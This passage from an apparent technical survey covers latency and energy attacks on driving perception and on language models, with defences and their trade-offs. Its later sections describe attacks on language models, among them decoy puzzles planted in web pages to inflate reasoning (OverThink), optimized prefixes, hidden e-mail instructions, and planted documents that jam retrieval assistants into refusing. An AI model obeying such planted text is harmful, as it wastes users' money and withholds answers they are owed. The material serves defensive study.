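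They tested the inputs on an Intel processor, an NVIDIA graphics card and a simulator of a chip that skips zeros. Image classifiers used only 1% to 3% more energy on the simulated chip, and the difference was too small to measure reliably on the graphics card. The paper's well-known thirtyfold increases came from language models. With ordinary photographs, the classifier ResNet-18 used 87% of the energy it would need without skipping zeros, so an attack that eliminated the entire saving would add only about 15%. According to *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), attackers can get similar results with much simpler images, such as pictures of uniform surfaces. A camera facing a blank wall might therefore produce the effect by accident.

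Multi-exit networks give an attacker more opportunity. They have small classifiers, called exits, at several depths, and computation stops at the first exit that is confident enough, so easy images need only a few layers. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) found in *A Panda?* that ordinary adversarial images, which are designed only to cause a wrong answer, often made these networks stop sooner because an early exit was confidently wrong. Their attack, DeepSloth, pushes every exit towards giving all classes the same probability, so that none is confident. On networks with 6 to 27 exits, it removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early. A single pattern applied to every image removed 5% to 45%.

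In one set-up, a small device ran the first layers and sent difficult images to the cloud. DeepSloth made the device send nearly all images there, which raised the average latency from 0.5 milliseconds to about 11 on one set of images and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. The abstract's figure of "1.5–5×" compares the added latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends on each image, rather than with the original latency, as Gu and colleagues explain in their survey of latency attacks.

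Engineers can fix both weaknesses by choosing hardware that meets the deadline even when the network saves no computation. If a device can run the whole network in 25 milliseconds, DeepSloth can drain its battery but can't make it miss a 33-millisecond deadline. The deadline is at risk when they size the hardware for the average image or rely on a distant server for the hard ones.

### Removing overlapping detections

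An object detector usually proposes several boxes for the same pedestrian. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, compares it with all the others and deletes those that overlap it too much, then repeats this with the next remaining box. If no boxes overlap, it deletes nothing and has to compare every pair:

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

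Comparing every pair of boxes takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 49,995,000 for 10,000. A graphics processor performs many comparisons at once, so the time does not rise immediately as the number of boxes grows. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) models the time as constant up to a number of boxes that depends on the hardware, and as proportional to the square of the number of boxes beyond that.

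Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single faint pattern that, when added to any frame, makes a detector report many nonexistent objects while still detecting the real ones. *Overload* (2023) describes an attack on the small computers used in vehicles and other devices, where NMS takes a larger share of the time than on a powerful graphics card. The attack made a single image take up to ten times as long to process.

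These results may not carry over to real products. *Latency NMS Attacks* re-tests four published attacks, including these two, and calls them "just fantasy" in their current form. The attacks failed when prepared for a different version or size of the detector than the one under attack. Newer detectors also pass fewer boxes to NMS, at most 8,000 for YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5. *Latency NMS Attacks* concludes that an attacker cannot produce enough boxes to push NMS on a graphics processor past a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

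However, that budget is far looser than 33 milliseconds. In another attack that Gu and colleagues cite, the number of boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, which would miss the 33-millisecond deadline. But the detector also lost 82% of the objects it had found before. A subtler version, which made the detector lose 36%, took 24 milliseconds and would meet the deadline. Attacks on NMS alone may therefore have to damage detections obviously before they break a tight deadline, although one example can't establish this.

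### Tracking, lidar and shared perception

Tracking software links the detections in one frame to those in the next so that the car can estimate where each pedestrian is going. It compares every existing track with every new detection, and it typically keeps an unmatched track for perhaps 30 frames in case the object reappears. An attacker can exploit this by introducing phantom objects. Even if the detector is limited to 500 objects per frame, these could accumulate into 15,000 tracks over 30 frames, and the software would have to make 7.5 million comparisons per frame.

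The attack in *SlowTrack* (2023) creates such phantoms and keeps renewing them before they expire. On average, it made tracking 453.8 times slower and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times slower. The two figures differ so much because tracking normally takes little of the total time. If a stage takes a share f of the time and an attack makes it A times slower, then

total slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

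The two averages are consistent with a share of about 6%. The same formula shows how much slowdown a system can tolerate. If a frame takes 25 milliseconds and tracking accounts for 2 of them, an attacker has to make tracking take more than five times as long to push the frame past 33 milliseconds.

In a driving simulator, SlowTrack led to crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

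Some newer detectors do not need NMS and take the same time for every image. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed in *TrackFlood* that an attack can slow the tracker instead. They tested three such detectors on real driving videos with an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. Total time with the tracker ByteTrack rose by between 9% and 47%, but no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels, one detector missed the deadline on 62% of frames when paired with ByteTrack and on every frame when paired with another tracker, OC-SORT.

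Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of an image. The work needed to group those points and find objects among them also depends on the scene. The SlowLiDAR attack, which Gu and colleagues describe in their survey, slowed six lidar pipelines by altering the points slightly. One preprocessing step has no usable gradient, so the attack replaced it with a smooth approximation during the search for harmful inputs.

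In cooperative perception, vehicles share what their sensors pick up. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the messages from one vehicle and made perception in the receiving vehicle more than 90 times slower, at over three seconds per frame. The attack succeeded every time on their vehicle testbed. Existing defences check the finished detections for signs of tampering, so they start only after the delay has happened. According to the longer 2025 version of *CP-FREEZER*, lowering the cap on the number of proposed objects removes only part of the delay.

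The table shows how far each attack has been tested. A digital attack changes the data after the sensor has recorded it, which requires access to the camera, its software or the connection between them.

| Attack | How it reached the system | Where the effect was measured | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples on image classifiers | Digital | Chip simulator | 1–3% more energy |
| DeepSloth | Digital | Classifier split between device and cloud | About 11 ms instead of 0.5 or 7.4 |
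| Phantom Sponges | Digital | Detector tests | Slower NMS, real detections kept |
| Overload | Digital | Target device | Up to 10× |
| SlowTrack | Digital | Driving simulator | 28.4× on average |
| TrackFlood | Digital | Target device | Up to 13.5× |
| SlowLiDAR | Digital | Detector tests | Slower on six pipelines |
| CP-FREEZER | Altered radio messages | Vehicle testbed | Over 90× |
| SlowPerception | Projector | Physical tests; collisions in a simulator | 2.5 seconds on average |
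| DetStorm | Projector | Target device | Up to 8.1 seconds |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that an outsider without access to the car's data could delay its cameras. *SlowPerception* (2024) projected a pattern into the scene, creating phantom objects that added work for both NMS and tracking. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 75 metres. DetStorm, the attack in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* by Muller, Song and colleagues, also used projected light and raised the number of detected objects by 506%. None of the studies in the table tested a complete attack on a car in traffic.

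### Fixed-time designs and limits

A detector that always does the same amount of work is the most reliable protection for the detection stage, but it uses as much computation on an empty road as at a busy junction. It also leaves every later stage exposed, as TrackFlood showed.

A limit on the number of boxes or tracks lets a stage finish sooner on easy frames, but it has to apply before the step that takes the most computation. The re-test of NMS attacks included a defence that lowered the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that the software applies this maximum after NMS, so the number of comparisons stays the same. The lower maximum only reduces the work passed to the tracker, where phantoms can still accumulate from frame to frame.

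Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the limits inside the tracker. ByteTrack matches tracks with detections in three stages, and TrackShield caps both numbers at each stage. In the main test, the caps were 24 tracks and 20 detections, then 4 and 19, then 2 and 4, so the tracker never compared more than

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs

per frame, whatever the attacker sent. The proof covers only these comparisons. With a different tracker, which first computes a description of each object's appearance, that earlier step alone took almost 11 seconds under attack.

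TrackShield also monitors the number of tracks for unusual growth. If the growth continues, it admits fewer new tracks and deletes recent or poorly matched tracks. The table gives results for SlowTrack on the Jetson. The deadline was 50 milliseconds because this pipeline often took more than 33 milliseconds even without an attack.

| Condition | Tracks held, average | Tracking time, average | Whole pipeline, P99 | Frames later than 50 ms |
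|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.9 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.6 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

Without an attack, the defence slightly lowered a standard tracking score, which penalises missed objects, false ones and confused identities, from 57.6 to 56.5. During the attack, the defended tracker delivered its results on time but held only 1.8 tracks on average in scenes that normally had about 20, because it also deleted real objects that had just appeared. The rest of the car's software must therefore treat the alarm as a failure of perception, since otherwise it could respond to a nearly empty list as if the road were empty.

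### What a limit costs in a crowd

Suppose 30 people are crossing a street and the tracker accepts 20 detections per frame. If it keeps the detections with the highest confidence, it drops ten people, often those who are small, distant or half-hidden. A child stepping out between parked cars could easily be among them. An attacker who knows the rule might also give phantom detections high confidence so that they displace real people.

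TrackFlood tests this trade-off on busy driving scenes, where the detector RT-DETR reported about 23 objects per frame. The test applied the limit between the detector and the tracker and used the weaker attack, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels.

| Maximum detections per frame | Normal detections kept | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 1.08× |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
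| 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01× |

A limit of 10 prevented an 8% slowdown but discarded more than half of the normal detections. This trade-off is not worthwhile, because an attack of this strength had not caused RT-DETR and ByteTrack to miss any deadlines. The detections were not checked for correctness, so the figures do not show exactly how many real objects the limit dropped.

TrackShield sets its caps at about the 99th percentile of the counts seen in normal video, so each cap affects roughly the most crowded 1% of normal frames. The tests took normal and attacked frames from the same video, so the caps could work less well for a car that drives from a quiet road into a city centre. It seems better to base the caps on the deadline. If the tracker can process 60 detections in the time available, the cap should be 60, even if the road normally has only ten objects on it. A device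 that can't process a realistic crowd in time needs faster hardware or a lower speed limit for the car.

### Adversarial training, timeouts and backup systems

Adversarial training can also teach a detector to ignore phantom objects. On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, the method in *Can't Slow Me Down* raised the frame rate from 13 to 43 frames a second, cutting the time per frame from 77 to 23 milliseconds. Unlike a cap on detections, it doesn't discard those above a fixed number. But it doesn't guarantee protection against new attacks, and Hong and colleagues found adversarial training inadequate for multi-exit networks.

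A timeout works against any attack, including unknown ones. Shumailov and colleagues recommend measuring the time or energy that normal inputs need and stopping any computation that exceeds a threshold. This protects a battery well because the device reports an error and moves on to the next input. In a moving car, however, an error message every 33 milliseconds is no better than a late answer, so a fallback has to take over.

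A simpler backup detector that takes 5 milliseconds must start no later than 28 milliseconds into the frame. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore lists detecting likely missed deadlines while the computation is still running as a requirement for driving software. The backup should have a fixed running time and its own processor, because an attack that overloads a shared processor would delay both models. Running the backup on every frame would use more energy but remove the need to predict missed deadlines.

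A fast controller can sometimes serve as the backup in place of a second detector. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a driving system in which perception takes about 16 milliseconds and a separate controller, which takes less than half a millisecond, keeps correcting the steering and speed between perception results. When those results arrived only five times a second, the system still drove about as well as before, whereas a version that simply repeated its last command failed badly. This evidence doesn't cover the longest delays in the projector tests, where results arrived only once every 2.5 seconds.

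The car has to stop in those cases. Shumailov and colleagues cite draft safety standards under which a self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings slows to a halt in its lane and alerts the driver. This is much safer than driving on with old information, though the advantage is smaller on a motorway. An attacker with a projector could still bring traffic to a standstill by triggering these stops.

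### Measuring the worst case

The test should run on the device that will go into the vehicle, with the same model format and software. Gu and colleagues locked the Jetson's clock speed in both of their tracking studies, which makes timings repeatable. Engineers should also repeat the test on a hot device with its other programs running, because a processor slows down when it overheats. They need to time each stage and the whole chain from camera to control command, since the chain can miss its deadline even when each stage is on time.

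Engineers can find much of the worst case without designing an attack. They can feed NMS the largest number of boxes the detector can pass on, arranged so that none overlap, and test the tracker the same way with tracks and detections. If the total time stays within the deadline, no image can make those stages late. If it doesn't, the next step is to search for inputs that produce close to that many boxes, tracks and detections.

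Random noise is a poor substitute for that search. In a small TrackFlood check on six frames, noise left the average number of detections at about 7.5, while an optimised change of the same strength raised it to 10.5. The search should target each stage separately and then the total time. Tests of a tracker also have to last much longer than its memory. With TrackShield's caps alone, the number of tracks was still growing when measurement ended, so a longer test would have given a worse result.

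The report should give the average, 99th-percentile (P99) and longest observed processing times per frame, along with the share of frames that missed the deadline and the longest run of consecutive misses. At 30 frames a second, a 1% miss rate means 18 late frames a minute. If they are scattered, the car may drive normally, but 18 in a row leave it without new information for 0.6 seconds. The report should also give accuracy, because a system that misses most objects can finish quickly.

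The longest observed time is only a lower bound on the true worst case. *Toward the Right Analytical Model* argues that a fixed worst-case time is too pessimistic and an average is unsafe, and suggests expressing timing as probabilities instead. This approach suits ordinary variation in traffic and hardware, but not inputs an attacker has chosen.

Finally, engineers should run the search again with the defences switched on. The published tests of TrackShield and of the limits in TrackFlood used attacks designed for undefended systems, which can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Gu and colleagues' survey reports a test of twelve ways of cleaning images, such as compression and blurring, in a system that sends difficult images to the cloud. Once the attackers took the cleaning into account, they defeated all twelve and again forced at least 99.8% of the attacked images into the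 cloud.

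## Limiting what one request can cost a language model

An object detector can report only a limited number of boxes, which limits how long one frame can take to process. The e-mail provider's language model has no such limit, because it keeps generating text until it produces a stop token, which ends the output. The provider has to set a limit itself, and a sensible choice depends on how much computation each extra token takes.

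### What a long answer costs

The model first processes the prompt, and a graphics processor can handle all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Each token of the answer then takes a separate pass through the whole model. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the server stores some intermediate results for each token processed or generated. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token and occupies memory until the answer ends.

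Let n be the number of tokens in the prompt and T the number in the answer. If each new token takes a fixed amount of work a, plus an amount b for every earlier token that the model looks back at, writing the answer costs about

C(T) = aT + b(nT + T²/2)

For a model with 8 billion weights, b is roughly a/30,000. With a 1,000-token prompt, a 200-token answer then takes about 207a of computation and a 20,000-token answer about 27,300a, or about 130 times as much computation for 100 times the length. At ordinary lengths the squared term matters little. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* that computation rose almost in a straight line with output length on two models of about this size. Without the cache, computation would grow with the cube of the length.

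Memory use grows faster. At 50 tokens a second, the short answer takes 4 seconds and the long one takes 400. The cache holds an average of 1,100 tokens during the short answer and 11,000 during the long one, so the long answer occupies ten times as much memory for a hundred times as long. If each token takes 128 kilobytes, a card with 40 gigabytes free can hold about 250 of the short requests at once but only 14 of the long ones.

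Longer answers also cost more money. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) give a price of $50 per million tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the 2026 revision of *OverThink*. At that rate, the short answer costs one cent and the long one costs a dollar.

### Overthinking and unbounded drift

At every step, the model assigns the stop token some probability h. If h stayed constant, the average answer would be 1/h tokens long, which is 200 tokens for h = 0.5% and 20,000 for h = 0.005%. In practice, h is tiny in mid-sentence and rises sharply when the answer seems complete. An attacker can keep h low throughout or give the model more work before the answer seems complete.

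In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking from unbounded drift by whether a long output still serves the task and is still heading towards a stop. A model that overthinks meets both conditions. For example, it might check the date nine times before correctly answering whether a meeting has moved. If either condition fails, the model is drifting, as it would be if it started a summary and then repeated one sentence until the server cut it off. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, and overthinking can turn into drift.

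Researchers know little about the causes of overthinking, partly because it looks like an extreme form of normal work. One clue comes from puzzles that Kumar and colleagues gave to three reasoning models. A Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a task made of many small, easily checked steps leads a model to check and backtrack repeatedly. A model that can't check its steps will probably backtrack less.

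Drift is better understood, at least in models that only handle text. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and others in which, once a model had repeated a sentence, the probability of repeating it again rose with almost every repetition and then levelled off at a high value. If that value is 95%, a loop that reaches it will run for another 19 repetitions on average.

Parts of the model called induction heads contribute to repetition. They copy earlier patterns, so if "Monday" followed "on" before, they raise the score of "Monday" after the next "on". This helps a model learn from examples in its prompt, but when these heads outweigh the rest of the model, it keeps repeating the same text. Models may also fall back on repetition when they are uncertain. In experiments by Ivgi and others, models that became less certain moved from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate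 text and finally to word-for-word repetition. One training method that penalised repeated tokens cut the rate of repeated four-token sequences from 44% to 1.3%.

### Suppressing the stop token

Dong and colleagues' attack, Engorgio, requires the model's weights. It uses gradients to find a prompt of 32 tokens that makes the stop token unlikely. Nobody can predict where the model would have stopped, so the search lowers the stop token's probability at every position. It also favours prompts whose continuation has a high probability under the model, which makes the effect more stable.

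Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio on 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the combined length of prompt and output for a model called Samantha rose from 314 to 3,952 tokens. Finding a prompt for a model with 7 billion weights took less than three minutes on one graphics card, and the attacker can reuse the prompt. However, all 13 models date from 2023 or earlier, and more random sampling weakened the attack. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of Samantha's outputs that reached a 1,024-token limit fell from 90% to 24%. Prompts made for one model worked unevenly on others. On a model called Koala, 96% of outputs reached the limit with a prompt made for a close relative, but only 21% did with one made for the older model Koala was built from.

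Attackers can also put the harmful input in a picture. Zhang and colleagues list an attack called verbose images, which changes a picture's pixels so that a model writes a description about eight times the usual length. LingoLoop makes models produce repetitive descriptions that run to 2,048 tokens.

An attacker may not need to optimise the prompt. *BenchOverflow* (January 2026), by Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, measures the extent to which harmless-looking plain-text prompts make models write abnormally long answers. Anyone can type such a prompt, and a filter that looks for strange strings would not catch it.

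### Adding work to the reasoning

OverThink requires even less access, because the attacker never has to contact the service. The attacker plants a decoy puzzle in a web page or file that a reasoning model will read while answering someone else's question. The model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question, usually correctly. The answer looks normal to the user, but the extra reasoning tokens increase the bill for whoever pays for them.

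The best-known result is a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens for OpenAI's o1, but only on the easiest questions. The attack raised o1's use from between 160 and 1,300 reasoning tokens, depending on the type of question, to between 7,150 and 7,710 for every type. The decoy therefore added a nearly fixed amount, about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens, so the multiple was smaller for questions that already took more reasoning. A decoy tailored to the surrounding text raised GPT-5's average to about 15,500 tokens without lowering its accuracy.

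*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a 20-token prefix that makes a model begin its reasoning with a short expression of doubt. The target is short because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, and one unexpected token can divert the model from a longer target. The search also favors prefixes that make the model attend to its opening doubt whenever it writes a word such as "wait" or "however", and that keep its predictions uncertain, since a model normally grows more certain as it approaches an answer. This version requires access to the model's weights. A second version only queries the model and uses the results to estimate which untried prefixes are most promising.

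The first version raised the average output of R1-7B, a small reasoning model, from 424 tokens to 13,346 on school mathematics problems, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. This is the paper's headline 31.5-fold increase. On a larger model, QwQ-32B, it raised the average only from 991 to 3,298. On harder problems, R1-7B's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many outputs hit the limit before they contained an answer. Users would notice this drop in accuracy, whereas OverThink's victims might not notice that attack.

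### What worked on commercial models

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Largest increase reported | Result on commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | The weights | About 13× | Not tested |
| OverThink | A page or file that the model reads | 46× | Worked on models from several companies, including GPT-5 and Fable 5 |
| Chatter Attack, first version | The weights | 31.5× | 1.2× and 1.4× on DeepSeek-R1, 1.9× to 2.7× on o3, with prefixes made for smaller models |
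| Chatter Attack, second version | Queries | 18.5× | 2.6× to 12× on DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

Dong and colleagues also attacked a service, but they had set it up themselves on rented hardware with an open model. The evidence for OverThink is much stronger, covering nine reasoning models and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Codex's reasoning grew by up to 4.3 times and Claude Code's by up to 2.8 times, while their programs still passed every test.

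Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, and Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These are totals, so some of the increase may come from newer models reasoning longer in general, but the results do show that the newer models still have the weakness. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and neither OverThink nor Chatter Attack reports results for the leading models that have since replaced it.

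An attack's best result is also a poor guide to its effect elsewhere. When Miao and colleagues ran the older attacks on R1-7B with school mathematics problems, Engorgio lengthened outputs only from 424 to 569 tokens, and the four versions of OverThink reached between 500 and 851. Because they ran the competing attacks themselves, the comparison may have favoured their own attack, but a provider should still test its own model instead of relying on published figures.

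### Capping the output

Miao and colleagues also tried several defences on a small emulated service. It ran R1-7B on one graphics card and received a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. One request in ten was an attack from a pool of 20 accounts.

| Condition | Requests running at once | Cache memory in use | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 2.2 | 0.1% | 78.8 |
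| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 60.3 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 71.3 |
| Text loop detector | 9.1 | 9.2% | 58.6 |
| Second model that judges the reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% | 67.5 |
| Stopping suspicious outputs early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 44.2 |
| Spending limit, attacker uses one account | 13.2 | 15.0% | 64.5 |
| Spending limit, attacker changes accounts | 15.6 | 15.9% | 45.8 |

The service in these tests was under strain but had not failed. Even without a defence, most of the cache memory was free, and the wait for the first token rose only from 22 to 40 milliseconds. Miao and colleagues attribute the odd result for early stopping to new attacks taking up the capacity it freed, but requests arrived at the same rate in every test, so stopping some of them early should have reduced the load. The figures have no error ranges, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

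The output cap did as well as anything else in the table, and it is the simplest measure. The server counts tokens outside the model, so nothing in the prompt can change the count. If a share p of requests are attacks that run to a cap of L tokens, and normal answers average m tokens, the model writes

(1 − p) + pL/m

times as many tokens as usual. With 300-token summaries and one request in ten an attack, a cap of 16,384 lets the total rise to 6.4 times the normal amount. A cap of 1,000 keeps it to 1.2 times.

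The same cap would cut off legitimate long answers. A subscriber who asks for a 20,000-token report would get only the first 1,000 tokens, and the provider would still pay to generate them. If hidden reasoning counts towards the cap, the subscriber may get no answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that users can end up paying for incomplete or empty answers.

The provider can avoid much of this harm by setting a different cap for each task, such as 1,000 tokens for a summary and 4,000 for a draft. For longer documents, it could offer a button that continues from where the text stopped. The model would have to process the existing text again, but that is much faster than generating it. Attackers can still choose the task with the highest cap or send more requests that each stay below it, so the provider also needs limits on total use.

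### Budgets for reasoning

A reasoning budget limits only the intermediate tokens and reserves room for the answer. This could be very effective against OverThink. If a question normally takes 500 reasoning tokens and the decoy adds 7,000, a budget of 2,000 removes about four fifths of the extra tokens. However, the model may use its whole budget on the decoy and have to answer without reasoning about the question.

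Token budgets are hard to set mainly because legitimate tasks vary so much in length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro normally used about 240 tokens on a school mathematics problem and 5,980 on a task in Terminal Bench, a set of computing tasks. A budget large enough for the Terminal Bench task would let an attacker increase the tokens used on the mathematics problem 25-fold, and a budget small enough to prevent that would stop the Terminal Bench task before it finished.

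Some services therefore choose the amount of reasoning from the difficulty of the request. Kumar and colleagues point out that planted text could push such a service into a setting that uses more reasoning. They propose estimating the effort from the user's question and ignoring retrieved material. This seems a good rule where an outsider controls only the retrieved text, but it does not protect against an attacker who is the user and asks a hard question.

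### Detecting loops and forcing a stop

A detector could in principle stop runaway output without cutting off long answers that are making progress. Zhang and colleagues describe RecurrentDetector, which monitors the model's internal activations as it generates text. It ends the output when the current state is nearly identical to an earlier one, with a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means both point in the same direction. In tests on six open model designs, it was right 95.24% of the time, and each check took 0.36 milliseconds.

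The detector also stopped 2.59% of normal outputs. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then among a million requests it would interrupt about 25,900 legitimate ones to catch at most 1,000 attacks. Tables and lists of similar items are probably the most likely to be interrupted, since they repeat a pattern for good reason. A provider could reduce the harm by using the alarm to trigger a second check before ending the output. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

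An attacker can evade loop detectors by making the model repeat an idea in new words. Miao and colleagues used a simpler detector that looked for repeated four-word sequences and for text that compresses unusually well. It caught fewer than 5% of Chatter Attack's outputs because the model reworded the same argument each time. A second language model that judged whether the reasoning was excessive still missed up to 65.6% of the attacks, because excessive reasoning looks much like the long reasoning a hard problem needs. Both checks ran only after an output was complete, by which time an attack had typically used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens.

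Checking the prompt first would save that computation. Engorgio's prompts and Chatter Attack's prefixes look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter can flag some of them. But Dong and colleagues found that the filter also rejected an unacceptable number of normal requests. OverThink's decoys are readable and contain no forbidden requests. Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial or open safety filters on them, and none flagged the decoys.

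PD³F schedules requests and cuts short outputs that seem maliciously long. It rates each request by its running time, peak use of the graphics processor and its memory, and input and output lengths. When the service is busy, PD³F uses these ratings to decide which requests to serve. To cut an output short, it raises the stop token's score. Adding 5 to that score multiplies the odds of stopping by about 148. If the probability of stopping had been 1 in 20,000 per token, the output would then end after about 135 more tokens on average.

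Zhang and colleagues, some of whom helped to design PD³F, report that it detected more than 99% of three kinds of attack and raised the throughput of legitimate requests by up to 500%. They also acknowledge that it can mistake a legitimate but demanding request, such as one for a long program, for an attack. The forced stop could then cut the program off before it is finished. If the stop token normally has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen at each step in the middle of a program, the same boost gives a 36% chance that the program will end within the next 3,000 tokens.

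PD³F was much less effective against the later Chatter Attack. It cut R1-7B's average output on school mathematics from 13,346 tokens to 6,698, which is still about 16 times the normal length. Attackers who know PD³F's thresholds might do even better by keeping each request just within the range of legitimate heavy use.

### Charging for tokens

If users pay for each token, an attacker must pay for any expensive prompts he sends himself. Dong and colleagues exclude OpenAI's per-token pricing from their threat model and focus on free and subscription services, many of which limit the number of requests instead of the number of tokens. The obvious strategy on such a service is to make each request as long as possible.

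Pricing by use works badly against OverThink because the attacker plants the text and someone else pays. The company that runs the application pays the extra cost under a flat subscription, but under per-token pricing the user can end up paying for reasoning they can't see. Charging for tokens also discourages legitimate long tasks, though less than a cap does, since a user who needs a long report can still buy one.

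A spending limit protects the victim from an unlimited bill but may stop their work halfway through the month. It did little to protect the emulated service, where each account could spend $5, or about 100,000 output tokens. The test contained about 100 attacks of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens each, at most 1.5 million in total. Twenty accounts could generate 2 million tokens, so an attacker who spread the requests evenly across them would never have reached the limit. The value of a spending limit therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

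### Whether saving tokens counts as security

Many researchers have tried to shorten models' reasoning simply to save money. LAPO, which rewards a model during training for staying within a suitable length, reduced token use by up to 40.9% and slightly improved accuracy. CoT-Valve, a fine-tuning method that makes reasoning length adjustable, cut QwQ-32B's reasoning on school mathematics from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list such methods as mitigations for overthinking but argue that most are efficiency measures, because their developers tested them on ordinary questions and not against an attacker.

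It is still reasonable to count them as security measures, because they are often easy to install and can reduce the damage from attacks that their designers never considered. Miao and colleagues tried two prompts that tell the model to reason concisely. The better one reduced R1-7B's average output under Chatter Attack from 13,346 tokens to 5,088.

But 5,088 tokens is still 12 times the normal length, and accuracy under attack fell from 70% to 35%. The attacker apparently couldn't search again with the defence in place during these tests, so a determined attacker might do better. Lowering the average length also doesn't limit the maximum.

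Some efficiency methods may even help an attacker. CGRS suppresses words such as "Wait" once the model's confidence passes 0.9, but Chatter Attack keeps the model uncertain, so its confidence might never get that high. Other methods give harder questions more computation, so an attacker can increase the computation by sending hard questions. DeepSloth exploited the same weakness in image classifiers that stop early when they are confident.

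Until someone tests these methods against an attacker who knows about them, it seems right to treat them as ways to save compute and to rely for protection on limits that the server enforces outside the model. The methods can still allow the provider to make those limits stricter. If fine-tuning reduces the reasoning on legitimate requests to a third of its former length, the provider can cut the reasoning budget to about a third without interrupting more of those requests. This reduces the maximum reasoning an attacker can waste in one request by the same proportion.

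## Protecting retrieval systems and agents from text that stops their work

A reply can be useless even if it is short, arrives quickly and takes little compute. Suppose the e-mail provider's assistant reads a message containing a hidden instruction to report that the inbox is empty. The subscriber gets a one-line answer within a second, and the answer is too short to reach the output cap.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in the material a language model works on. The model may follow them because it receives its own instructions and the material as one stream of text. Qi and colleagues count this as a threat to availability at the inference stage because injected text can make a model "do dummy tasks or just ignore real tasks". Later research has found that text can have this effect without containing an instruction.

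### Documents that make a model decline to answer

Many assistants look things up before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The provider's help assistant might search a collection of help pages and subscribers' posts. An embedding model turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. The system then gives the language model the question and the few documents closest to it, often five.

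*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted document can make a retrieval system decline to answer a particular question, an attack the paper calls jamming. Part of the document resembles the question, so the search finds it. The rest pushes the model towards a refusal, such as a statement that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe. The researchers found this second part by trial and error, changing one token at a time and keeping changes that brought the reply closer to a refusal. The attacker has to query the system repeatedly and edit the document, but doesn't need to know which models the system uses.

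The search retrieved more than 97% of the planted documents for their target questions, and none for other questions. On six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the attack blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had previously answered, although most of the retrieved documents were genuine. Users are unlikely to suspect an attack, because model responses often cite a lack of information.

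There is little evidence on larger models. Documents prepared against the small models blocked at most 13% of questions on eight larger ones. Documents that Shafran and colleagues prepared against the target model itself blocked three out of ten questions on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one out of ten on GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024. Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. This is plausible, since it takes less to make a model refuse if it already refuses readily, but the comparison covers only three models, and other safety rankings showed no clear relationship.

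The optimised text is mostly gibberish, with an average perplexity of 291 compared with 16 for genuine documents, so a perplexity filter can catch it. But an attacker can instead write a plain instruction to refuse, which reads normally and blocked up to 90% of questions on some models. StruQ and SecAlign address this by putting instructions and data in separate fields and fine-tuning the model to follow only those in the instruction field. SecAlign also trains the model to avoid the replies an attacker wants. The table gives the share of questions blocked on Llama 3 and Mistral for three kinds of refusal, with 20 questions per test.

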